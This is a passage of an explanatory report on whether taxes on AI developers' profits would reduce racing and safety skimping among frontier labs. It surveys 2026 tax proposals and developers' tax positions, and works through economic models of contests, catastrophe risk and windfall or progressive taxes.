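# Whether taxing AI profits would slow dangerous racing between developers

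## The race between AI developers and the taxes proposed on their profits

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. Some economists and AI governance researchers think these companies hurry, and spend too little on safety, because whoever gets ahead stands to make so much money. On this view, a tax on AI profits would make them hurry less, which would reduce danger as well as raise revenue. Critics dispute this for reasons that range from how corporate tax works to what motivates the people in charge.

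Few American companies are in the race in late 2026. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ahead of OpenAI and xAI, while Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its computing capacity. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which bought it shortly before going public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Positions shift quickly, and by late October the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI over the summer. Chinese developers compete with all four American companies, which matters for any tax that one country imposes alone.

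A company races when it develops AI faster than it would without rivals and sacrifices safety to do so. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On this reading, Anthropic feels pressure to race even though it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' money against the "responsible development" of AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

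The usual worry is safety skimping, which means spending less time, money or computing power on safety to finish sooner. Two press reports about OpenAI are the standard examples. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient. Both reports rest largely on unnamed insiders. They show that a hurried company can save time on safety testing, but neither shows that a shorter test missed a danger.

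Developers race for a prize, which is how much better off a developer would be, in money or otherwise, if it won than if it didn't. If the winner would earn $100 billion a year and the runner-up $30 billion, the monetary part of the prize is $70 billion a year.

### Slower AI, a slower race and a safer race

People who say a tax would "slow AI down" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

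A tax on AI profits could slow AI development without making developers less tempted to skip testing. Suppose two developers each need twelve months to build a model and would like three more to test it. If the tax deters some of their investors, both can afford fewer chips, and building now takes eighteen months. Either developer can still get to market three months before the other by skipping its tests, and if being first is worth as much as before, the temptation is just as strong.

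Suppose instead that the tax halves the profit that the first company to arrive can keep. A three-month lead is then worth half as much, so a company may decide to run its tests after all. In this case the tax reduces racing itself, meaning the hurry that comes from rivalry.

Even if a tax slowed the race, that would not guarantee that the race became safer. A developer with a smaller budget might cut its safety team first. The more careful of two competing companies might give up, or a less careful competitor abroad might catch up while both wait. But a tax that made safety work cheaper relative to everything else could reduce the danger without delaying any models.

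### How a tax on profits works

A corporate income tax applies to a company's profit, which is its revenue minus its costs. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of costs has $3 billion of profit, and at the US federal rate of 21% it owes $630 million. A company whose costs exceed its revenue owes nothing, and it can generally deduct the loss from its profits in later years.

A company subtracts deductible costs from its income before its profit is taxed, so the state in effect bears part of those costs. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) gives the example of a business that buys a $500,000 machine. Under the 2025 tax law, the business can deduct the full price in the year of purchase, even if it pays for the machine over a decade. At a 21% tax rate, the deduction saves it $105,000, provided it has profits to deduct from. The same applies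 to a rack of AI chips. A profit tax therefore reduces both the reward for winning the race and the cost of trying to win, and much of the dispute over its effects is about how nearly these two reductions offset each other.

A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits above a set threshold. Ignoring other taxes, if the winner of the race makes $100 billion in profit and the runner-up makes $30 billion, an ordinary 50% tax leaves them with $50 billion and $15 billion. The prize for winning, measured as the gap between them, falls from $70 billion to $35 billion. A 50% windfall tax on profits above $40 billion leaves the winner with $70 billion and does not affect the runner-up, so the prize falls to $40 billion. The two taxes cut the prize by similar amounts, but the runner-up keeps twice as much under the windfall tax. That could matter for safety, because a company that expects to do well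 without winning has more to lose in a catastrophe.

The usual justification for a windfall tax is that it falls on economic rent, which is profit above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If investors put $10 billion into a company and would have settled for a profit of $1 billion a year, but the company earns $3 billion a year, then $2 billion of that is rent. The state could take half of the rent, or nearly all of it, and the investors would still find the investment worthwhile. Such a tax appeals to finance ministries because it raises revenue without reducing investment, but for the same reason it may do little to slow developers down.

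In practice, rent is hard to identify, especially in a race. If a $10 billion bet on an AI company has a one-in-five chance of paying off, investors who back five such companies spend $50 billion and can expect one success, which has to return $50 billion for them to break even. A tax authority that looked only at the successful company would see $10 billion invested and $50 billion returned, and might call most of the difference a windfall. Taxing it would take money that investors needed to make the bet worthwhile. The same tax can therefore leave investment unchanged or discourage it, depending on its threshold and how it treats losses from the failed companies.

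### The proposals of 2026

American politicians proposed AI taxes throughout 2026, mostly to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation by employers, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax. Only a few fall on company profits, including a windfall profits tax and a higher corporate income tax. Public ownership would also give the state a share of profits. Ramzanali wants taxes to make companies pay a fair share, charge data centers for the costs they impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit concentrated power. Discouraging speculative investment comes closest to slowing developers down, but the catalogue presents it as an economic aim, without mentioning dangerous models.

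The largest proposal, which Senator Bernie Sanders made in June, is a one-time tax that would require the biggest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) lists dividends, housing and other public needs as uses of the money. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American around $1,000 in its first year. For existing shareholders, the tax would work rather like a 50% tax on everything the company later earns, since they would own half as much of it. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the law professors who devised the scheme call the bill an important step in "mitigating the risks of AI" and say they want the public to have an owner's voice inside the companies. Their hope concerns who controls a developer, which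 is a separate matter from whether a smaller reward would make it hurry less.

Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would also draw on technology companies' profits, to deal with job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would instead tax tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models, and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's tax on the energy that data centers use, which she linked to health care, jobs and education, and a plan by the Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow to fund apprenticeships. Senator Ron Wyden, who wanted to help workers who lose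 their jobs to AI, proposed a new excise tax and smaller tax breaks for data centers in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports heavier taxation because he thinks AI may bring extreme inequality.

Outside Congress, Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax that would fall most heavily on the most profitable companies. The tax is meant to protect government revenue as income shifts from workers to owners and profits become concentrated in a few firms. The shift is a concern because taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue, as Ramzanali notes.

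The sponsors of these plans did not list slowing the race among their purposes. Wamhoff and colleagues at the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) sort the possible aims of AI taxes into a fairer distribution of gains, payment for specific harms, and public ownership. They touch on rivalry when they compare data center construction to the redundant railroad lines that competing magnates once laid, but their complaint is about waste. Academic work comes closer to addressing the race. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI companies shift onto others, and examine whether taxes could address them. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers have settled what they want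 a tax to achieve.

In Congress, Senator Mike Rounds has objected that taxing AI would slow its development. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he told Roll Call, with China in mind. Even if American development did slow, the companies that remain wouldn't necessarily test their models more carefully. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, which opposes special taxes on AI, expect profit taxes to have a different effect. In Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, they recommend taxing the profits from AI rather than cutting write-offs for data centers, because they think this would capture the gains from AI without harming American competitiveness. If they are right, a profit tax would be a good way to raise money but would do little to slow development.

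### Which developers pay income tax now

Of the four leading American AI developers, only Google's parent, Alphabet, clearly pays a large federal income tax bill. ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* puts Alphabet's 2025 U.S. profit at $144.4 billion and its effective federal rate at 7.9%, or roughly $11 billion in tax. Tax breaks kept that rate well below the statutory 21%. Among the other large technology companies that finance and supply AI, Meta paid 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%. Most of these profits come from older businesses such as advertising, software and retail, so a tax on "AI profits" would need a rule for which part of Alphabet's income counts.

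Ramzanali wrote in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* supports this for OpenAI, citing a reported operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Close to half of OpenAI's costs that year were payments to Microsoft, one of its investors, so some of what OpenAI spends already becomes taxable income at a supplier. SpaceX reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion when it published its accounts in May. Gardner's *The Final Frontier of Tax Avoidance* (2026) found in the same documents that SpaceX has also claimed $1.9 billion in income tax breaks that it believes an audit would probably disallow.

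Anthropic's position is less clear. Its prospectus of October 26 shows a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes nearly all of it to a change in the book value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and some other items, including share-based pay, the company made $1.62 billion from its operations. It also took in more cash than it spent. Its taxable profit would differ from both the reported loss and the adjusted profit. Companies can deduct much of what they pay staff in shares, and Anthropic has earlier losses to carry forward, so its tax bill for 2026 seems more likely to be small or zero than large.

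A new profit tax would therefore collect little at first from the three developers that depend most on AI. If it changed their behavior soon, it would be by changing how much profit they and their investors expect to keep years from now.

Supporters of the tax believe that developers would hurry less if they expected to keep less of the profit. Some critics reply that a tax would not change the incentive to race if the government shared developers' costs as well as their profits. Others think that developers race for power, prestige or belief, that the technology giants would keep spending to protect their existing businesses, or that governments eager to stay ahead would replace whatever money the tax took away. Some people who agree that racing is dangerous would rather tax computing power or unsafe conduct.

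## The case that a smaller prize would slow the race

Frymire (2023), in *Capping AGI profits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that governments limit how much a company can earn from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Ordinary businesses would never reach the limit, but a company taking risks for an enormous payoff would have less to gain. In a follow-up post, Frymire considered taxing AI profits more generally, at rates from 20% to 80% or more, so that less money would go into the race and developers would find it easier to coordinate. Frymire also warned that companies that lost investors might stop paying for safety research, so some of the tax revenue would have to support it.

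Neither post contained a model, but economists and AI researchers have built several that show more exactly when a smaller prize should help. In the models that include a catastrophe, a lot depends on how large the prize is compared with what a developer would have without winning.

### How much rivals spend on a prize

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend effort or money to improve their chances of winning a prize, and none of them gets back what they spent, win or lose. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives lawsuits, lobbying, election campaigns and competition for patents as examples. In the basic version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

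Suppose three equal developers compete for a prize of $900 million. Each spends $200 million, has a one-in-three chance of winning, and comes out $100 million ahead on average. None would gain by spending more, because another $1 million would raise a developer's chance of winning by about 0.11 percentage points, which is worth only about $1 million. If the prize fell to $450 million, the last million each developer spent would return only about half a million, so each would cut its spending to $100 million, where an extra million is again worth a million.

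With N equal rivals, each puts in (N−1)v/(N²c) units of effort, where v is the prize and c is the cost of one unit. If N = 3, v = 900 and c = 1, each rival puts in 200 units. Halving the prize halves each rival's effort, in this case to 100 units.

The cut leaves each developer's chance of winning at one in three, because its rivals have cut back as much as it has. Much of what contestants spend only offsets what the others spend, so a smaller prize looks like a way to slow a race without giving up much.

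How sharply spending falls depends on costs. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that when every unit of effort costs the same, rivals spend a fixed fraction of the prize, which is two thirds in the example above. If each further unit costs more than the last, as might happen with scarce chips and engineers, spending can fall faster than the prize. In the paper's example with quadratic costs, halving the prize halves effort and cuts its total cost by three quarters. Corchón proves that effort always rises with the prize in a broad family of contests between equal rivals, and shows that a larger prize also attracts more contestants. The direction of the effect is therefore well established in the theory, but its size is not.

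The formula assumes that developers bear the full cost of their spending, with no tax deduction. It also leaves out danger, so it doesn't predict whether developers who spend less on speed would take more care.

### When finishing first means taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team.

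Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity needn't involve hostility. Suppose again that the winner would earn $100 billion and the runner-up $30 billion, and that both would get nothing after a disaster. If they care only about money, their enmity is 0.7, because the $70 billion prize is 70% of the $100 billion the winner would earn.

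The model has three versions, each with a different assumption about what teams know. In the clearest, every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, Δ, is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it, while losing would be worth only 0.1 (the leader's 50% chance of success times the 0.2 that a loser gets). The second team would overtake, so the leader has to take fewer precautions. At a safety level of 0.25, the second team would have to drop to 0.05 to win. Winning and losing would then both be worth 0.05, so it would have no reason to try. The leader therefore settles on Δ/e, which here is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25,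 and the race ends in disaster three times out of four. When Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

Halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.5, and at 0.2 the leader takes every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know about one another. The race can still be very dangerous, however, because the leading teams are often close in capability. With three teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 0.4, Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that the same reduction in enmity raises the average chance of a safe outcome from 12.5% to 25%.

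To reduce enmity, the authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, but they do not discuss taxes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) make the connection to money in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which studies a pledge by developers to donate part of any extreme profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winner and loser, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lower enmity.

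A tax could do this too, but only if it shrinks the prize relative to what the winner has at stake. The following calculation is this report's own. An ordinary 50% profit tax would halve both amounts, so enmity would stay at 0.7 and the leader would be no more careful. A 50% windfall tax on profits above $40 billion would cut the prize to $40 billion and leave the winner with $70 billion, so enmity would fall to 0.57. If Δ is 0.2, the risk of disaster would drop from 71% to 65%, a modest reduction for a tax that takes $30 billion.

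### Why the fear of a catastrophe may not be enough

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the threat of ruin from a catastrophe does not deter any developer from racing, because a catastrophe caused by one developer would also ruin those that had held back.

Tan considers two rivals who must decide when to deploy a powerful AI. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 billion. Each rival then faces an expected loss of $20 billion from catastrophe whichever of them deploys first, so a rival choosing between going first and going second can ignore that loss. It only has to consider whether an 80% chance of the prize covers the $10 billion cost, which it does once the prize reaches $12.5 billion.

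A developer would wait until the AI was worth $37.5 billion if it counted only its own expected loss, and $62.5 billion if it also counted its rival's. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the value at which deployment makes sense without changing the value at which developers deploy.

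A smaller prize would delay deployment. Tan recommends sharing the gains so that the runner-up gets something too. If the runner-up received 40% of the AI's value in the example, the advantage of going first would be only 20% of that value. Neither side would deploy until the AI was worth $62.5 billion, which is the right moment for the two of them together. With an equal split, going first would bring no advantage at any value. By this report's calculation, a tax that took 80% of the winner's gain would also delay deployment until $62.5 billion, as long as the developer couldn't deduct the $10 billion.

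Tan's result depends on the assumption that holding back achieves nothing because the rival will deploy regardless. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the threat of a bad enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to their players deciding before the race begins. If today's developers can still persuade one another to wait, the size of the catastrophe matters more than Tan allows and the prize matters somewhat less.

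Another of Tan's results limits what a tax could do. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe, but its rival's has only a 70% chance. In the example, letting the rival go first adds $10 billion to the developer's expected loss from catastrophe. Avoiding that added loss is enough to justify the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the prize were almost nothing.

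Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies may race toward AGI even when they expect to lose by reaching it. This happens in their model when the market is above a critical size. Each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of being first. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A tax that only cut developers' budgets would therefore delay AGI in this model but could still make it more dangerous. This makes the argument for shrinking the prize stronger than the argument for cutting budgets, although a profit tax might do both.

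### Gan's model of three developers

The most detailed support for the argument comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models three equal developers during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gives 5% of its computing power to safety and divides the rest between research and serving customers. A developer that gives more to research reaches the end of this period sooner but has less time to learn how to control each new generation of models.

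A developer's payoff is three quantities multiplied together:

- the survival factor, which is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe during the takeoff period
- a discount for arriving later, at 0.25% a month
- Πp + B, where Π is the commercial prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what its business is worth even if it doesn't win

A catastrophe at any developer reduces the survival factor for all of them. A developer's survival stake, everything it would lose in a catastrophe, is therefore Πp + B. Gan sets Π at 3B. A developer level with its two rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its stake is 3B/3 + B = 2B.

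Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Gan sets κ, the sensitivity of the contest, at 0.075 per month, so each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning.

How hard such developers race depends on what they gain by arriving sooner. Arriving a month sooner than planned would raise a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, this is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of its stake. The discount adds another 0.25%, so the developer gains 2.75% by hurrying.

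The developer weighs this against the extra danger. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in danger if the whole industry took a month longer. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%.) A developer that delays alone achieves only a third of that reduction, so it will accept the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, or V is at least 8.25% a month. If all three developers had to delay together, none would gain or lose a lead, and delay would be worthwhile once V reached 0.25%.

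Gan's general formula for the point at which racing developers stop speeding up is

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The last symbol, π, is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain or lose, Π/(Π + NB). With three developers and Π = 3B, it is 3B/(3B + 3B) = 0.5. The right-hand side is a hurdle that the value of a month must clear before anyone slows down. Here it is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, so over nine tenths of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

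The rest comes from discounting and from the hazard externality, which is the risk that a developer's speed imposes on the others. When one developer slows down, all three become safer, but it considers only its own benefit.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In Gan's model, three racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, complete the takeoff period in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research share that was best for all three together, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

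Gan removes one cause at a time to find out how much of this 69-point gap comes from the contest. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers instead take full account of the danger their own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores most of the harm it does responds more strongly to every reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

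The 91% figure is more relevant than the average for judging a tax that removed the whole prize, because developers would still be ignoring much of the harm they might do to others when the tax took effect. If strict liability or a similar rule had already made them account for the full danger, the contest's contribution would be closer to 39%.

These results assume that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports results for a risk of 25%. The gap is then much smaller, and the contest accounts for 69% of it when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the race, since discounting and the hazard externality would make developers hurry at least as much. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at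 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. If even a full-speed race carries a risk of only 10%, these results offer little support for shrinking the prize.

The model also can't show that developers race for money. Gan assumed that racing developers give half of their computing power to research and chose the value of κ that would make them do so, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards a head start. Discounting and the hazard externality could justify only a hurdle of 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the rest. If developers do race that hard, something about being first must be driving them. The model treats it as a commercial prize, but the equations would be the same if part of it were power or fame, which a tax on profits wouldn't reduce.

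### What a tax on the prize would do

Gan does not model a tax, but reports what happens when π falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The calculation that follows treats that drop as a tax, which is this report's interpretation.

With three developers and a prize Π of 3B, a tax that takes two thirds of the prize and leaves B untaxed reduces Π to B. The prize's share of the industry's total stake falls from 0.5 to B/(B + 3B) = 0.25. The contest's part of the hurdle falls from 7.5% to 3.75% a month, which lowers the whole hurdle from 8.25% to 4.5% a month.

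For a single developer, a one-month lead still adds 1.7 percentage points to its chance of winning, but those points are now worth only a third as much. Its survival stake has also fallen, from 2B to about 1.33B, so a month's lead improves its position by 1.25% instead of 2.5%. The incentive to get ahead has fallen by only half, although the prize has fallen by two thirds, because a developer that expects to earn less also has less to lose in a catastrophe.

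At this hurdle, Gan finds a research share of 8.4% and a 49% risk of catastrophe, compared with 50% and 75% without the tax. The table adds two heavier taxes. Gan reports the research shares and risks at these hurdles for other purposes. This report matches the hurdles to tax rates and uses Gan's formula for arrival dates to calculate the length of the takeoff period in the third row.

| Share of the prize taken | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
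|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two thirds | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| About 85% | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| All | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Such a tax would have to be heavy. Taking half of the prize lowers the hurdle to 5.75% and leaves the risk between 53% and 75%. The tax would also achieve less if the prize were larger. At nine times B, developers in the model put as much computing power as they can into research, and the risk is 81%. Taking two thirds of that prize only brings it back to 3B, where the risk is 75%. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, taking two thirds of the prize lowers the hurdle from about 1.7% to 1.2%, a smaller proportional cut than in the main case.

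Still, these are large effects for a single tax. Taking away two thirds of the prize adds a delay of 11 months and lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, without inspectors, an agreement between rivals or a withdrawal of investment. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the developers do, and a developer with less to win uses more of it to serve customers.

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Several of the inputs strongly influence the tax's estimated effect. The three developers are identical, so none has a lead large enough to let it slow down or is so far behind that it would give up. They can't respond to the tax by cutting safety work, because safety's share of computing power is fixed at 5%. The calculation also leaves out foreign developers, whom an American tax wouldn't reach.

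The tax also has to fall on the prize and not on the rest of the business. If it took two thirds of B as well, π would still be 0.5, the hurdle would still be 8.25%, and developers would race exactly as before. Senator Sanders's stock tax would have this problem because it would fall on the whole company. A windfall tax with a high threshold comes closer to taxing the prize alone. But its designers would need to know in advance roughly what a developer would earn without winning, and nobody knows that yet because the industry's profits lie mostly in the future.

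Finally, Gan's payoff formula treats research as free. Developers choose how to use computing power they already have, and spending on chips or engineers doesn't reduce their earnings. A tax on the prize in this model therefore involves no deductions for such costs, which companies can take under a real profit tax.

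## The case that a tax on profits would change nothing

Tax economists tend to like taxes on economic rent, the profit beyond what investors require, because they don't change business decisions. Devereux (2024), in *An Excess Profits Tax*, repeats this old argument in support of a new British levy. A company that wants as much rent as possible will choose the same plan whether or not the state takes a share. Suppose a fast launch would earn a developer $10 billion in rent and a careful launch would earn $8 billion. A 50% tax would leave $5 billion and $4 billion. The fast launch would still pay better, as it would at any tax rate below 100%.

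Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, conclude that a government able to identify the rents from AI could tax them at close to 100% without discouraging investment. They count this as an advantage because they are studying how governments could raise revenue, and they leave aside taxes meant to reduce the danger from AI. But the same result counts against the idea that such a tax would make developers hurry less.

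Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, a research group, think that raising revenue and slowing AI down conflict as aims for any special tax on AI. A tax that sharply reduced the use of AI would leave little to tax, so one that raised serious money would probably do little to slow AI down. They don't expect a tax on true windfalls to discourage AI at all.

None of these economists was writing about a race. Their reasoning carries over to one in two ways, which depend on different assumptions.

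### If developers can deduct what they spend on the race

In the contest described earlier, three developers each spend $200 million competing for a $900 million prize. At that level of spending, another $1 million brings in only about $1 million.

Suppose the state now taxes profit at 50%, lets developers deduct what they spend, and refunds half of the losers' losses. Another $1 million of spending then brings in only $500,000 after tax, but it also costs the developer only $500,000, because the state bears the rest. No developer has a reason to spend less, so each still spends $200 million.

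Without a tax, a developer expects to make pv − x, where p is its chance of winning, v is the prize and x is its spending. With a profit tax at rate t, it expects to make (1 − t)(pv − x). The tax multiplies expected profit by the same number at every level of spending, so the level that was best before the tax is still best.

Unlike a tax on profits, a tax on gross winnings allows no deduction, so it reduces the prize but not the cost. Each developer then expects (1 − t)pv − x. At a 50% rate, the three developers behave as if the prize were $450 million, and each spends $100 million.

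The two taxes also raise different amounts. Under the profit tax, the winner pays $350 million on a profit of $700 million, but the state refunds $100 million to each loser and keeps only $150 million. Under the tax on winnings, the state collects $450 million. Each developer makes $50 million on average after either tax, so the extra $300 million comes entirely from money that developers no longer spend trying to beat one another.

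So the conflict Gordon and Patel describe between raising revenue and slowing developers doesn't arise in this contest, because a heavier tax on winnings does more of both. The conflict would return if lower spending shrank the prize, but the contest fixes the prize in advance.

In practice, the closest thing to a tax on gross winnings is a tax on revenue. Britain's digital services tax, for example, takes 2% of certain technology companies' British revenue. A 2% tax on winnings would reduce each developer's spending in the contest from $200 million to $196 million. A rate high enough to reduce spending substantially would also burden a runner-up with plenty of revenue but no profit.

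Ordinary profit taxes resemble the neutral tax more closely, especially in the United States, where companies can deduct the price of AI chips immediately. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a company can face a negative tax rate on an investment, meaning that the tax system subsidizes it, if the company writes off the equipment early and also deducts the interest on the loan that paid for it.

A temporary tax could make matters worse. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund study, warn that temporary taxes on excess profits can change investment decisions in a way that permanent ones need not. In a race, developers could deduct their spending while the tax was in force and collect the prize after it had ended. If all three developers had other profits to deduct from, a 50% tax that expired before anyone won would halve the cost of competing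 without reducing the prize. By this report's calculation, each would then spend $400 million, twice as much as with no tax.

### If the tax shrinks the prize and the survival stake together

In Gan's model, which has no costs to deduct, a flat tax fails for the same reason as a tax on the whole business. A 50% tax on everything a developer earns halves the value of a month's lead, but it also halves the developer's stake in surviving, so the developer takes the same risks as before.

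The result would be worse if the winner could avoid the tax more easily than the runner-up. Hebous and colleagues note that multinational companies can shift profits abroad, and that assets such as patents and software make this easier because they are mobile and hard to value. Suppose that each developer paid a 50% tax on its ordinary business but the winner paid none on the prize. The prize's share of the industry's total stake would rise from a half to two thirds. By this report's calculation, a developer would then accept delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 10.75% a month, instead of 8.25%. This would raise the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75% to 81%.

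A second model leads to the same conclusion about flat taxes without treating the prize as a single sum. After several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when two developers that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

Each developer in the game chooses at every moment how fast to work, from a complete pause to full speed. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both developers stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard is the rate at which this happens, so a hazard of 4% a year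 means roughly a 4% chance of disaster in the coming year.

Until then, each developer earns a profit of exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. Its profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and falls at rate β as its rival's capability increases. Because α is larger than β, both developers' profits rise when they advance at the same speed. Development costs nothing. Developers add up their future profits, giving less weight to distant years and to years they may not survive to see.

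A flat tax at rate t multiplies each year's profit by 1 − t. It therefore multiplies the values of racing and restraint by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is the better choice. This holds only because the developers lose nothing but their own profits in a disaster.

### What a progressive tax would do

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes no tax, the faster developers' profits grow with capability, the more tempted they are to race. A tax would have to slow that growth to reduce the temptation, as a progressive tax does because its rate rises with profit. The following example uses the model's formulas, but the figures and the tax are this report's own.

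Suppose the safety threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5), with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. If both developers race, each one's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. If racing carries a hazard of 4% a year, it adds five percentage points of growth and four points of risk, so it is worth slightly more than pacing. At a discount rate of 12%, a developer values racing at 16.7 times its current annual profit and pacing at 14.3 times.

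In general, when the hazard above the threshold is constant, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if the hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

which is 5% here. The discount rate drops out. So does a flat tax, since profits that grow by 10% a year before a flat tax also grow by 10% a year after it.

Now suppose the tax rate rises with profit so that each 1% of extra profit before tax adds only 0.5% after tax. For instance, a developer earning $10 billion might keep $8 billion, one earning $40 billion would keep $16 billion, and one earning $160 billion would keep $32 billion, which are average tax rates of 20%, 60% and 80%. This halves both α and β. Racing now raises after-tax profit by 5% a year and pacing by 2.5%, so racing adds 2.5 points of growth for the same four points of risk. Pacing is worth 10.5 times current after-tax profit, and racing is worth 9.1 times.

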